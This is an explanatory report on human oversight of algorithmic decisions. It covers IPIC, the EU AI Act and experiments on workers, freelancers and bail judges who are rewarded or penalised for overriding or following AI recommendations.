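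The Home Office could also argue that the law on automated decisions does not cover IPIC. It maintains that the tool only puts cases in order, and a place in a queue is not a decision to detain or remove anyone. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO's draft guidance also excludes systems that only apply rules set by people. That exclusion makes sense for a simple rule that an official has chosen and understands, but less sense when someone else wrote a large set of rules and the caseworker sees only the result. The caseworker can then defer to the rules as readily as to a trained model.

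The EU's AI Act is more specific about the reviewer. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse any of its outputs. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

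The Act does not bind the Home Office's work in the UK, and IPIC might fall outside it even in France or Germany. The Act's introductory text says the definition of AI should not cover systems based on rules defined only by people to carry out operations automatically. But the comparison still shows a gap that detailed oversight rules can leave. Article 14 requires that a caseworker be able to override a recommendation, which the caseworker can do here by writing a justification, but it does not require disagreeing to be as easy as agreeing. A regulator could argue that a form that rewards quick acceptance conflicts with the duty to keep people aware of automation bias, but a well-designed warning on the screen might satisfy that duty.

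These provisions were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as migration and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

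### Whether oversight rules protect people or the system

Ben Green, who researches algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, doubts that rules like these can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide. People struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and the policies seldom require anyone to test whether they can. In the experiment described earlier, Italian and German professionals followed a discriminatory model as often as a fair one even after a warning, which supports his view.

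Green's other objection is that oversight rules can legitimise poor systems. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. This reassures the public, although nobody has shown that the person catches the errors. It also moves the blame from those who chose the system to the official who clicked "accept". The Home Office gave a version of this answer when it told the ICO that staff review every IPIC recommendation that would affect a migrant. The ICO repeated the assurance in its reasons for letting the Home Office keep parts of the documents secret, although it based its ruling mainly on the risk that people would evade enforcement.

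Green wants to put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that, besides catching errors, a human reviewer may be there to explain a decision, take responsibility for it or treat the affected person with dignity, and that the law should specify which of these roles the reviewer has. A caseworker who misses most of IPIC's errors could still listen to a migrant's account and give reasons that a lawyer can contest. This is a good argument for keeping people involved, but it does little to support the Home Office's approach if caseworkers who accept a recommendation don't have to give reasons.

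A more practical reply is that weak oversight is better than none while a system is already in use. A caseworker who catches one bad recommendation in five still spares some people an unjustified enforcement action. Green could accept this and still object to an agency that presents the caseworker's review as proof that the system is safe. The Home Office could measure how well caseworkers catch errors by mixing recommendations it knows to be wrong into a training copy of IPIC and counting how many they reject. It could then repeat the test, requiring a justification for both accepting and rejecting a recommendation, or for neither. It could publish the results without revealing any rule that would help someone avoid enforcement.

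## Experiments that pay or penalise people for departing from AI advice

Experimenters can vary a single payment and watch what people do, which nobody could do at naviHealth.

In January 2025 the press reported an experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and the business school ESMT Berlin. Decision-makers received a recommendation from an AI model and either followed it or chose something else. Managers then set the decision-makers' bonuses. According to the press release on ResponseSource, managers paid less to people who had departed from the recommendation, even when their own judgement had led to a better result. Decision-makers responded by following the AI against their better judgement, and their decisions got worse.

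The release does not give the number of participants or describe the task. It also omits how much lower the bonuses were, how much worse the decisions became, and whether the "managers" had ever managed anyone. The researchers offered the full paper on request. Without these details, the experiment is evidence that such a penalty can occur, but not of how large or common it is. Headlines such as TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* presented a laboratory result as a finding about workplaces, and the release's reference to "many organisations" encouraged this.

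The accounts also differ on what managers paid bonuses for. The release describes a bonus based on the decision, while Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations, even when correct* describes one based on outcomes. Gaskell adds in *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* that penalties were especially likely when an override ended badly.

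Punishing a failed override sounds reasonable, and Ruth and Daniel, the two invented workers with the same override rate, can show how reasonable it is. Out of 100 cases, their manager would see these results:

| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode the AI and was right | 8 | 1 |
| Overrode the AI and was wrong | 2 | 9 |
| Accepted the advice and was right | 88 | 81 |
| Accepted the advice and was wrong | 2 | 9 |

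If the manager sees one case without knowing whose it is, a failed override is 4.5 times as likely to be Daniel's as Ruth's, so it is a fair reason to worry. A failed acceptance is also 4.5 times as likely to be Daniel's. The two ratios match because each of them overrides exactly as often as the AI errs. A manager who cuts a bonus for a failed override but not for a failed acceptance is therefore treating equal evidence unequally. A successful override is eight times as likely to be Ruth's, which makes it the best sign of skill in the table, yet Kremer and his colleagues found that managers paid less for it.

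The managers' decisions may have been defensible, since someone who rejects good advice on a hunch and gets lucky hasn't earned a reward. The release calls the overrides justified but doesn't explain whether managers could see the justification. Managers sometimes saw all the recommendations, sometimes one and sometimes none, but the release doesn't report how the bonuses differed between those conditions. An employer would want to know, because a manager who never sees the recommendation cannot punish anyone for ignoring it. The researchers recommend that managers be able to understand and evaluate the AI's advice, and Gaskell quotes them asking for tools to evaluate the reasoning behind an override. The second proposal looks more useful, because a manager who sees the recommendation but not the worker's reasons can tell that the worker departed from it but not whether the departure was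 justified.

### Why a worker may follow a less accurate AI

A worker can have a reason to accept poor advice even if no manager is watching. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, set this out in a short model. For each case the worker either accepts the AI's answer, which takes no effort, or works out an answer alone, which costs effort *c*. A right answer earns a reward *g* and a wrong one incurs a penalty *b*, whichever way the worker arrived at it. The average payoffs are:

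- Accepting: P(AI right) × *g* − P(AI wrong) × *b*
- Deciding alone: P(worker right) × *g* − P(worker wrong) × *b* − *c*

The chance of being wrong is one minus the chance of being right. Substituting that into both lines and rearranging, the worker does at least as well by accepting whenever

P(AI right) ≥ P(worker right) − *c*/(*g* + *b*).

If *g* = *b* = 10 and *c* = 2, the last term is 2/20, or 10 percentage points, so a worker who is right 85% of the time will defer to any AI that is right at least 75% of the time. If the AI is right 80% of the time, deciding alone would raise her chance of being right by five percentage points, which is worth 0.05 × 20 = 1 to her but costs 2.

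In the model, she already knows how accurate she and the AI are, so a course on the AI's weaknesses would not change her choice. Raising the stakes would, because with *g* = *b* = 100 and the same effort, the gap shrinks to one point. Priya, the invented caseworker who had to justify each rejection, followed the same rule, with a *c*/(*g* + *b*) of 0.2 and so a threshold of 60%.

The model has no manager, but one like those in Kremer's experiment is easy to add. Suppose, for illustration, that the manager deducts 2 whenever the worker decides alone. Her cost rises from 2 to 4 and the threshold falls from 75% to 65%, so she will now defer to an AI that is wrong more than twice as often as she is. If the manager deducts 2 only when she decides alone and gets it wrong, she expects to lose just 0.15 × 2 = 0.3, and the threshold falls only to 73.5%. To lower it to 65%, the manager would have to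 deduct more than 13 for each failure. The disagreement between the press accounts therefore matters, because a modest penalty on every departure from the advice discourages a good worker far more than the same penalty on her failures.

Holstein and colleagues call the gap between the worker's accuracy and her threshold a misalignment of incentives, which is too strong for some jobs. If *g* and *b* cover everything at stake, spending 2 to gain 1 is a waste, and her employer should be glad that she defers. The problem arises when other people have more at stake than she does. If a wrong answer leaves her 10 worse off and a patient 1,000 worse off, those five points of accuracy are worth 50 to the patient, but she still has no reason to make the effort. Holstein and colleagues accept that in low-stakes work people may reasonably give up a little accuracy to save effort.

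### When a mistake costs more because the AI advised against it

In that model, a wrong answer is equally bad for the decision-maker whether or not the AI recommended it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) drops this assumption. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that a risk score, which researchers typically treat as extra information that helps a judge or doctor form a view, can also set a default, an expected action that has a downside to depart from. The recommendation then changes what the decision-maker wants to do as well as what she believes. For example, a judge may hesitate to release a defendant whom the algorithm rated as high-risk, and a doctor may fear the consequences, including legal ones, of departing from a recommended procedure.

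Suppose a judge must choose between two possible answers, and the penalty for a mistake is 10 if she followed the algorithm and 15 if she went against it. If she thinks the recommendation has a probability *p* of being wrong, her average penalty is 10*p* for following it and 15(1 − *p*) for overriding it, so she will override only if *p* is above 0.6. This is the same threshold as Priya's, although the judge has already read the file and has no form to fill in. Priya's employer could solve her problem by changing the software, but the judge's problem comes from how she expects newspapers, colleagues or an auditor to react to a bad outcome.

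Better information doesn't remove this disincentive, so McLaughlin and Spiess consider having the algorithm withhold some of its recommendations. Where the algorithm is barely better than a coin toss, its advice gives the judge almost no information but still creates a default that she may have to justify departing from. If the algorithm gives no advice in those cases, she can decide on the evidence and loses only the small amount of information the advice contained.

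Pressure can also push people towards overriding AI advice. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a model in which less skilled workers sometimes override an algorithm they ought to follow, because following it would reveal something about their ability. In separate experiments, evaluators have marked people down for relying on AI. An employer therefore can't assume that workers who worry about their reputation will accept AI advice too often.

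### Paying people to decide for themselves

If effort makes people defer too readily, an employer could pay for the effort. Holstein and colleagues add a bonus to their model for workers who decide alone and are right. The bonus cancels the effort cost, *c*, when it equals *c* divided by the worker's chance of being right. For the worker who is right 85% of the time, with *c* equal to 2, that is 2/0.85, or about 2.35.

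A larger bonus makes the worker reject advice that is better than her own judgement. With a bonus of 6, she would expect to gain 5.1 from it and put in effort worth 2. The AI accuracy needed for her to follow the advice would then rise above 100%, so she would decide alone even if the AI never made a mistake. To set the bonus correctly, an employer must know how hard each case is for each worker, but effort is difficult to observe.

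The researchers tested two bonuses on 180 people in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the image, the AI's answer and its confidence, from "very low" to "very high". They could accept the answer or solve the image themselves, in which case a grid of the 16 categories replaced the AI's answer. The researchers picked ten images on which people and the AI do about equally well, ten on which the AI does better and ten on which people do better.

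They then split the participants into three groups of 60:

- The first group earned 6p for each right answer, however they reached it.
- The second earned 3p for each right answer and a fixed bonus of another 3p if they had solved the image themselves.
- The third earned 3p for each right answer, and a targeted bonus of 6p for solving an image themselves, but only where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

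Nobody in any group could earn more than £1.80 from these payments.

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
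| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people far less willing to press "accept". This result is reliable even for groups of 60, although the paper's way of averaging exaggerates it a little. The researchers weighted participants by how precisely they could estimate each person's behaviour, and their formula gives the most weight to people who nearly always made the same choice. A plain average over the three kinds of image gives acceptance rates of about 48%, 21% and 33%.

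The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The paper reports the targeted bonus's one-point gain as highly significant, but this is hard to reconcile with its other figures. The gain is about 0.09 of a standard deviation, and with 60 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. A gain of that size would need more than 6,000 people per group to produce the reported test result. The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted the precision weights as extra participants.

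The same problem affects the most interesting result in the table, the rise from 49.9% to 57.3% on images where people beat the AI. A rise that large would be useful, and the model predicts one because the targeted bonus mostly rewards effort where the AI is weak. But by the same calculation, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in six if the bonus had no effect. The result is promising and worth repeating with more people.

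The researchers call it gaming when people solved an image and then gave the AI's answer, an "effortful detour" to collect the bonus. Some of it was, since one participant described choosing to solve images for the bonus even when the AI's recommendation was right. Another took the bonus when fairly sure of the answer and the AI agreed, which is hard to call cheating. The figures don't distinguish people who copied the AI from people who looked at the picture and reached the same answer. Even with no bonus to collect, people solved the image and then gave the AI's answer 17.3% of the time. In either case, the fixed bonus often paid people to solve images themselves without changing the final answer.

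On the images where the AI did better, the "accept" button was a poor measure of whether people used the AI's answer. With the targeted bonus, people accepted the AI's answer on only 52.3% of these images, down from 73.4% without a bonus, which the researchers call underreliance. But accuracy on these images was 87.1%, which means many people must have pressed "solve" and then given the answer the AI had just shown them. An organisation that counted overrides by button presses would have greatly overstated how often people disagreed with the AI.

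The fixed bonus was also too large, because the researchers greatly overestimated how long it would take to solve an image. They assumed 20 seconds, so that a person who solved everything would finish only 15 images in five minutes and earn about the same as one who accepted everything. The fixed-bonus group chose to solve most of their images and still completed almost 27 in that time, or about 11 seconds each.

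Multiplying the number of images completed by the accuracy gives roughly 16.3 correct answers per person without a bonus, 17.0 with the fixed bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. These differences may be due to chance, but people with the targeted bonus reported more mental effort and completed clearly fewer images than those with the fixed bonus. A manager who measured output would probably have cancelled the targeted bonus, which the researchers preferred.

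### What changes when the work is a job

Participants in this experiment earned an average of 81p from their answers, plus £1 for taking part, and had no further dealings with the researchers. Salaried nurses and loan officers are rarely paid for individual correct decisions. They care about their next appraisal, their colleagues' opinion of them and getting home on time, and a few minutes of sorting pictures cannot show how much a bonus would matter alongside those concerns. One session also cannot show whether people would learn to judge when to check or find ways to collect the bonus without checking. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that fixed salaries make their scheme harder to use and call for longer studies with professionals.

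The researchers also had the correct label for every image. An employer that can't tell which independent decisions were right can't limit a bonus to those. It could pay a bonus for every independent decision, but this would reward Daniel as much as Ruth. The paper suggests starting where organisations already log decisions and eventually see the results. It names medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as fields where heavy caseloads make deferring especially tempting.

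Participants also had no information that the AI lacked, since it had processed the same picture. This matters most for the targeted bonus, which pays people to think only when the AI is unsure. If an applicant's income on file is two years old, the AI may be very confident and wrong, and Ruth would get no bonus for pointing out the error. The scheme also depends on confidence scores that match the AI's real accuracy. The researchers adjusted their scores to match before the experiment, but an employer would have to keep checking them as the cases changed.

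In the model, reducing the effort of checking is simpler than paying for it and avoids most of these difficulties. Suppose an employer gives the worker time to check, counts that time as work, and puts the documents she needs on the same screen as the recommendation. If this lowers her effort from 2 to 0.5, she will defer only to an AI that is right at least 82.5% of the time, instead of 75%. The employer doesn't need to know who was right in each case, and the worker has no bonus to collect by pressing the right button. The change also helps her with the confident mistakes that a targeted bonus would miss, but it uses staff time.

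## Freelancers who follow AI less when an evaluator can see it

In Kremer's bonus experiment, managers paid less to people who departed from AI advice. Freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, seem to expect worse treatment for following it. When they knew an evaluator would see how often they took an AI's advice, they took less of it and made more mistakes.

David Almog of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management ran this experiment in July 2025 and reports it in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026). He hired 450 freelancers in the United States, all with experience in similar work, for a half-hour job that paid $10. An HR specialist would score them. Almog told them that 30% would get an offer to repeat the job for $20, and that the scores would guide who was chosen.

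### Fifty blurred images

Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. They answered first and then saw the AI's answer. If the two differed, they could keep their answer or switch to the AI's, but they couldn't choose a third category. Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time, and that it did well on some images people find hard but could miss some that look easy.

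He assigned them at random to three groups, which differed in what he told them about the specialist:

- In the private group, the specialist would see only a worker's final accuracy.
- In the public group, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.
- In the third group, the specialist would see the same two figures, and Almog had assured the specialist that every candidate had a strong record on Upwork.

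Everyone also learned that the specialist had been told to score them only on how accurately they were likely to do the same task with the same AI. A worker who believed this had no reason to reject good advice.

The second and third groups behaved almost identically, so Almog combined them. The main results are the same as in the November 2025 version of the paper.

| | Switching private | Switching visible |
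|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer (all images) | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer (where it differed from theirs) | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Right in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Across 50 images, workers whose switching was visible switched about two fewer times on average and finished with 1.35 fewer correct answers. Both differences were statistically significant.

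These workers do not seem to have made up the loss by looking harder at the images or by rejecting only the bad advice. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but the small rise in first-answer accuracy could easily be chance. They were also no better at choosing when to switch. Almog cancelled a random 14% of the private group's switches to match the other groups' rate. This reduced the private group's gain from the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the other workers' gain of 20.3 points. The extra overrides were therefore about as useful as random ones, like those of the invented worker Daniel.

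Like the participants in Holstein's experiment, Almog's workers had no private information, and none of them working alone was more accurate than the AI, so extra disagreement was almost bound to lower their accuracy. The same pressure might lead a nurse who does have private information to make some good overrides that she otherwise wouldn't have made.

Almog expected the reassurance in the third group to help, because a specialist who already thinks well of a worker has less reason to draw conclusions from a switch. It made no detectable difference. Workers spent longer on the screen that contained it, so they probably read it. Many later said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. But a single sentence about someone's record conveys much less than years of working together, so the fear might still fade as a manager gets to know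 the staff.

### What workers feared a switch would signal

After the task, Almog told workers that the firm would leave public feedback on their Upwork profiles. Workers could choose whether it ended by saying that they worked hard, were skilled, or had confidence in their own judgement. In the private group, 57.3% chose effort, 30.8% skill and 11.9% confidence. The other workers learned that their feedback would also state whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average. Of these workers, 25.8% chose confidence, more than double the share in the private group.

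Almog concludes that workers fear heavy reliance on AI will look like a lack of confidence in their own judgement. They had a reason to choose their statements carefully, because they expected future employers to read the feedback. But he had also reminded them that heavy reliance might concern those employers, and that the statement they chose could help. The test therefore shows how people defend themselves after someone raises the concern, and is weaker evidence that they were thinking about it during the task. Effort was also still the most common choice, at 48.7%.

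A later questionnaire supports his reading. In it, 283 of the workers rated how important it was to signal each trait to employers. They rated confidence in their judgement lowest for work in general and highest for work with AI. About 30% of the workers whose feedback would have disclosed their AI use asked Almog not to mention it, and he then left it out of everyone's feedback.

### When the workers became the evaluators

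Almog does not report whether the HR specialist marked people down for switching, so the workers' fear could have been mistaken. But he tested how workers would judge each other. Of the 135 who returned for the second job, he asked 93 whose switching had been visible to score 20 real profiles of other returning workers. Each profile showed a worker's accuracy and how often that worker had switched. Almog would then pair each evaluator with one of these workers, most likely one the evaluator had ranked highly, and pay the evaluator 25 cents for every answer the partner got right in the second job.

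The evaluators could therefore earn more only by picking accurate partners, but they still penalised reliance on the AI. One extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and one extra percentage point of switching to the AI's recommendations lowered it by 0.36. Adopting three recommendations thus lowered a worker's score slightly more than giving one wrong answer. The penalty was also common among individual evaluators. Switching had a statistically significant effect on the scores that 70 of them gave, and the effect was negative for 69.

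Some of this penalty may be sensible. If two workers both finish with 80% of answers right, but one switched on 10% of images and the other on 40%, the first must have been right on at least 70% before seeing any advice, while the second may have been right on only 40%. Luck plays a large part in a score based on 50 images, so an evaluator could reasonably also use unaided skill to predict who will do well next time. Almog doesn't report whether workers who switched less did better in the second job than others with the same accuracy, which would show how much of the penalty was a mistake.

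Justified or not, a penalty this large would give workers a strong reason to ignore good advice. In Almog's model of the task, a worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her first answer is below the AI's chance of being right. If she expects a penalty for switching, she subtracts it from that threshold. With an AI that is right 85% of the time and a penalty of 0.36, the threshold falls from 85% to 49%, so she would keep an answer she thought only 60% likely to be right.

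### How overriding comes to look like skill

Weitzner's model explains how workers could be penalized for following an algorithm even if everyone is rational and the manager wants only accurate forecasts. A worker predicts which of two outcomes will occur. Half the workers are skilled, meaning they are right more often than the algorithm, and the other half are right less often. Workers know which kind they are, but the manager doesn't. The manager sees the algorithm's forecast, the worker's forecast and the outcome. The worker wants to seem skilled because future pay depends on it.

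1. If there is no algorithm, workers can honestly report what they think, because being right is the only way to look skilled.
2. Once there is an algorithm, the most accurate arrangement is for skilled workers to use their own judgement and for unskilled workers to copy the algorithm.
3. Under that arrangement only skilled workers would ever override, so a single override would prove that a worker was skilled, even if the forecast turned out to be wrong. Unskilled workers would therefore want to override too.
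4. As more of them do so, an override becomes weaker evidence of skill. The process settles at the point where an unskilled worker who disagrees with the algorithm does equally well, on average, by overriding it or following it. Unskilled workers then override in some of these cases and follow in the rest.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the algorithm is right 80% of the time, skilled workers 90% and unskilled workers 60%. Under Weitzner's equations, unskilled workers would override the algorithm in about 55% of the cases where they disagree with it. Average accuracy would be 79.5%, slightly worse than the algorithm alone. It would be 85% if unskilled workers always followed the algorithm.

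Weitzner's own example is more extreme. The algorithm is right 60% of the time, skilled workers 62% and unskilled workers 55%. Unskilled workers override the algorithm nearly every time they disagree with it, and average accuracy is about 58.5%, almost exactly what it would be without the algorithm.

A firm could solve the problem by showing the algorithm's forecast only to the worker, so that nobody else can tell an override from an agreement. Almog's private group worked under similar conditions and did better. But Weitzner points out that the people who maintain the algorithm need to see its output, and that the firm would lose a way to learn who is skilled. The firm might also promise not to look and then look anyway. A long-term wage that doesn't depend on performance would remove the motive too, but it could attract mostly unskilled applicants.

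Almog's results fit the model's main prediction, but they do not test its explanation, which is that less skilled workers override the AI to pass as skilled ones. Almog found similar effects among freelancers with more and less experience on Upwork, but that experience is a rough guide to skill at recognising blurred images. Weitzner also intended the model for important, infrequent decisions, such as a forecast of a company's cash flow, because a manager who sees many results soon learns who is skilled. Almog's specialist, however, saw each worker's accuracy over 50 images.

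An earlier experiment suggests that career concerns are only part of the explanation. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people from the research platform Prolific did a similar image task. They earned a $5 bonus if one randomly chosen answer was right, and learned the result in a video call of a minute or two. Half knew that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average.

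The caller's opinion could not affect their pay, but this half still switched 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points, which reduced their chance of a bonus. They were also 55% more likely to say they felt uncomfortable about the call. Weitzner's workers override the AI to protect their future wages, but these participants had none to protect, so embarrassment is a more likely explanation. The effect was stronger among participants from ethnic minorities, but the Upwork experiment found no such difference, so this result needs to be replicated.

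### Supervisors and staff who use ChatGPT

Almog's HR specialist and video caller affected people through their expectations. A 2026 study in *The Leadership Quarterly*, led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, examined how supervisors judge employees who use AI tools such as ChatGPT. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors who knew whether an employee had used AI decided whether to trust the employee's report. They did not base the decision on the quality of the work. Employees who had not used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had.

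News accounts differ on whether an employer's policy helps. Tangermann writes that the penalty persists even where employers actively encourage AI. According to Avi Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science news site Hayadan, trust fell where the employer merely permitted AI, but explicit encouragement made the loss smaller and no longer statistically significant. Both could be right if a loss remained that was too small to distinguish from chance in the study. Blizovsky's account is probably the better guide because it is more specific about the policies.

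The study concerns whether people use AI at all, not whether they override its recommendations. A supervisor who learns that ChatGPT helped with a report may reasonably wonder whether the employee checked it. Disclosing AI use may not help, since Schilke (2026) cites research suggesting that people's disclosure can make others trust them less.

### Why one evaluator punishes overriding and another punishes following

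Kremer's managers penalised overriding, which seems to contradict these findings, but the studies differ in who judges the worker, what the judges see and what they would normally expect a worker to do.

| | Who judges | What they can see | The expected action | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer's bonus experiment | Managers | In some versions, the AI's recommendation | Follow the recommendation | People who depart from it |
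| Almog, first job | HR specialist | Accuracy and, in two groups, switches | Keep one's first answer | Workers expect it to be people who switch |
| Almog, second job | Fellow workers | Accuracy and switches | Keep one's first answer | People who switch |
| Meyers and colleagues | Supervisors | Whether the employee used AI | Do the work oneself, unless the employer encourages AI | People who use AI |

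The most promising explanation is which action was expected in each study. Kremer's decision-makers started from a recommendation, so they had to justify departing from it. Almog's workers had already committed to an answer, and the evaluator saw how often they changed their minds. Blizovsky's account of the Meyers study also fits, because an employer who encourages AI makes using it normal.

None of these studies changed the expected action while keeping everything else the same. Almog's second job could easily be adapted to do this by showing half of the evaluators how often a worker switched to the AI's answer and the other half how often the same worker rejected it. If the second half penalised rejections, the way an employer presents the figures would matter more than any settled opinion about AI.

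Another possibility is that managers trust AI more than their staff do. In a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of employees (Batchelder, 2026, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*). A manager who trusts AI this much might see an override as a mistake, while a colleague sees it as a sign of confidence. However, the survey didn't ask managers to evaluate anyone, and the supervisors in the Meyers study trusted people less for using AI.

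The best-tested claim is that visibility itself changes behaviour, which Almog found in two randomised experiments. In both, people rejected advice that would have made them more accurate, apparently to look better to whoever was watching. If the override rate rises after managers start to monitor it, some of the new disagreement may therefore be for show. As a precaution, an employer could appraise staff on their final accuracy, where it can be measured, and give the log of overrides only to the people who maintain the system. For this to work, staff would have to believe that their managers never look at the log.

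## Vending machine workers and bail judges: when overrides help and when they harm

Unlike Almog's freelancers, someone who refills a vending machine may have information the AI lacks, for example that the office upstairs will close next week. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how much freedom to give such workers at a Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 machines and 4,000 products. The retailer uses an AI system to decide how much of each product to stock. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to three groups. One group could not override the system, and another could override it freely. The third could reduce the quantity the system set for at most two products per machine.

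Unrestricted overrides cut inventory by 1.95%, which saves money because unsold stock ties up cash, but they also cut sales by 1.19%. Workers limited to two overrides cut inventory by 1.28% without hurting sales. The overrides that the limit prevented would therefore have cut inventory by roughly another 0.67% and lost the retailer 1.19% of its sales.

The paper appeared in July 2026, but Han lists a 2024 award for it, so the workers were supervising a system that is now at least two years old. A better system would leave them fewer mistakes to correct.

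### Why a limit can improve the choice

Suppose a worker thinks the system recommends too much of six products in one machine. If overrides are unlimited, she reduces all six, including a few on a hunch. If she is allowed only two, she must choose the ones she is surest about. As long as she tends to be right more often when she is more confident, her average override gets better. Zhao and colleagues found that workers with the limit did choose better products to override, as well as fewer of them. The retailer did not have to change the algorithm or train anyone.

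The invented workers Ruth and Daniel show how much this selection matters. When each was limited to five overrides and their hit rates stayed the same, they averaged 89.5. If each instead keeps the best five of their original ten, Ruth scores 95 and Daniel 87, an average of 91. Ruth still scores one point lower than she would without a cap, because she gives up three good overrides along with her two bad ones.

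The gains in the experiment were largest for experienced workers, for products whose sales were still growing, and for "high-incentive" products. Experienced workers have probably seen more machines run out or overflow. A growing product has a short sales history, so an algorithm has less data to use and a person's judgment can add more.

The result for high-incentive products suggests that workers chose more carefully when they had more at stake. For other products, convenience may have influenced them, since carrying fewer bottles to a machine is less work, and a worker who earns little from a product loses little when it sells out. Holstein's model of effort and reward would predict the same. An employer that lets staff override recommendations should therefore check whether overrides save them work at the company's expense.

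In a simulation, a personalised version of the policy raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%. That makes sense if some workers are better than others at spotting the system's errors, but a retailer would have to find out which workers are better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tried to find this out about judges.

### How to mark a judge's overrides when half the answers are missing

In the United States, a bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant points for factors such as age, criminal record and current charges, and recommended detention for about 16% of them. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so for 12% of its recommendations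 to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ended. This gives researchers a clear standard, but they can apply it only to defendants who were released, because someone in jail can't miss a court date. If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out which was right. Comparing misconduct rates among the defendants each judge released would also be unfair to lenient judges, who may release riskier people on purpose.

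Angelova and colleagues got around both problems in four steps.

1. The court's shift system assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people.
2. Among defendants with risk scores below a given cut-off, some judges released nearly everyone. Their cases show how the whole group behaves when free. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of the group that the judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to 100%.
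3. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs. This gave them the misconduct rate the algorithm would produce if it released 70%, 80% or 90% of all defendants.
4. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The algorithm recommended release for 84.5% of defendants, for example, and the researchers estimated that 13.8% of them would commit misconduct if all were released. If a judge released the same share of defendants and 17% of them committed misconduct, she would be no more lenient than the algorithm, so she must have chosen riskier defendants to release.

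About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm on this measure. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if they had released the same number by risk score. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random, but this estimate is much less certain, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

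The researchers add that the city could have had a lower misconduct rate by releasing everybody. They estimate the rate among all defendants at 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among those the judges released. But the number of people who committed misconduct would have been higher. Out of every 100 defendants, judges released 83, of whom about 13 committed misconduct. If they had released all 100, about 15 would have. Seventeen more people would have waited for trial at home, and one or two more would have missed court or been arrested, a tradeoff many people would accept.

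The main finding holds up well to the obvious objections. When the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society, since judges might reasonably worry more about violence than about missed court dates, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. At least 87% did worse when the researchers allowed for the possibility that the extended line could be wrong, by extending it only as far as the most lenient judge and assuming the best or worst about everyone else. Luck does not explain the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise.

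This evidence comes from one city and one simple points system. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal courts and finds only limited evidence about when judges' overrides help. It also concludes that these tools have so far had modest effects at most on judges' decisions.

### What the better judges seem to have used

About one judge in ten did better than the algorithm. The estimates were too rough to identify those judges reliably, so the researchers compared the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others. This second group makes up more than a tenth of the judges and includes some who probably did worse than the algorithm.

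The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar ages, records and charges. A court administrator could not have told the groups apart by override rates alone.

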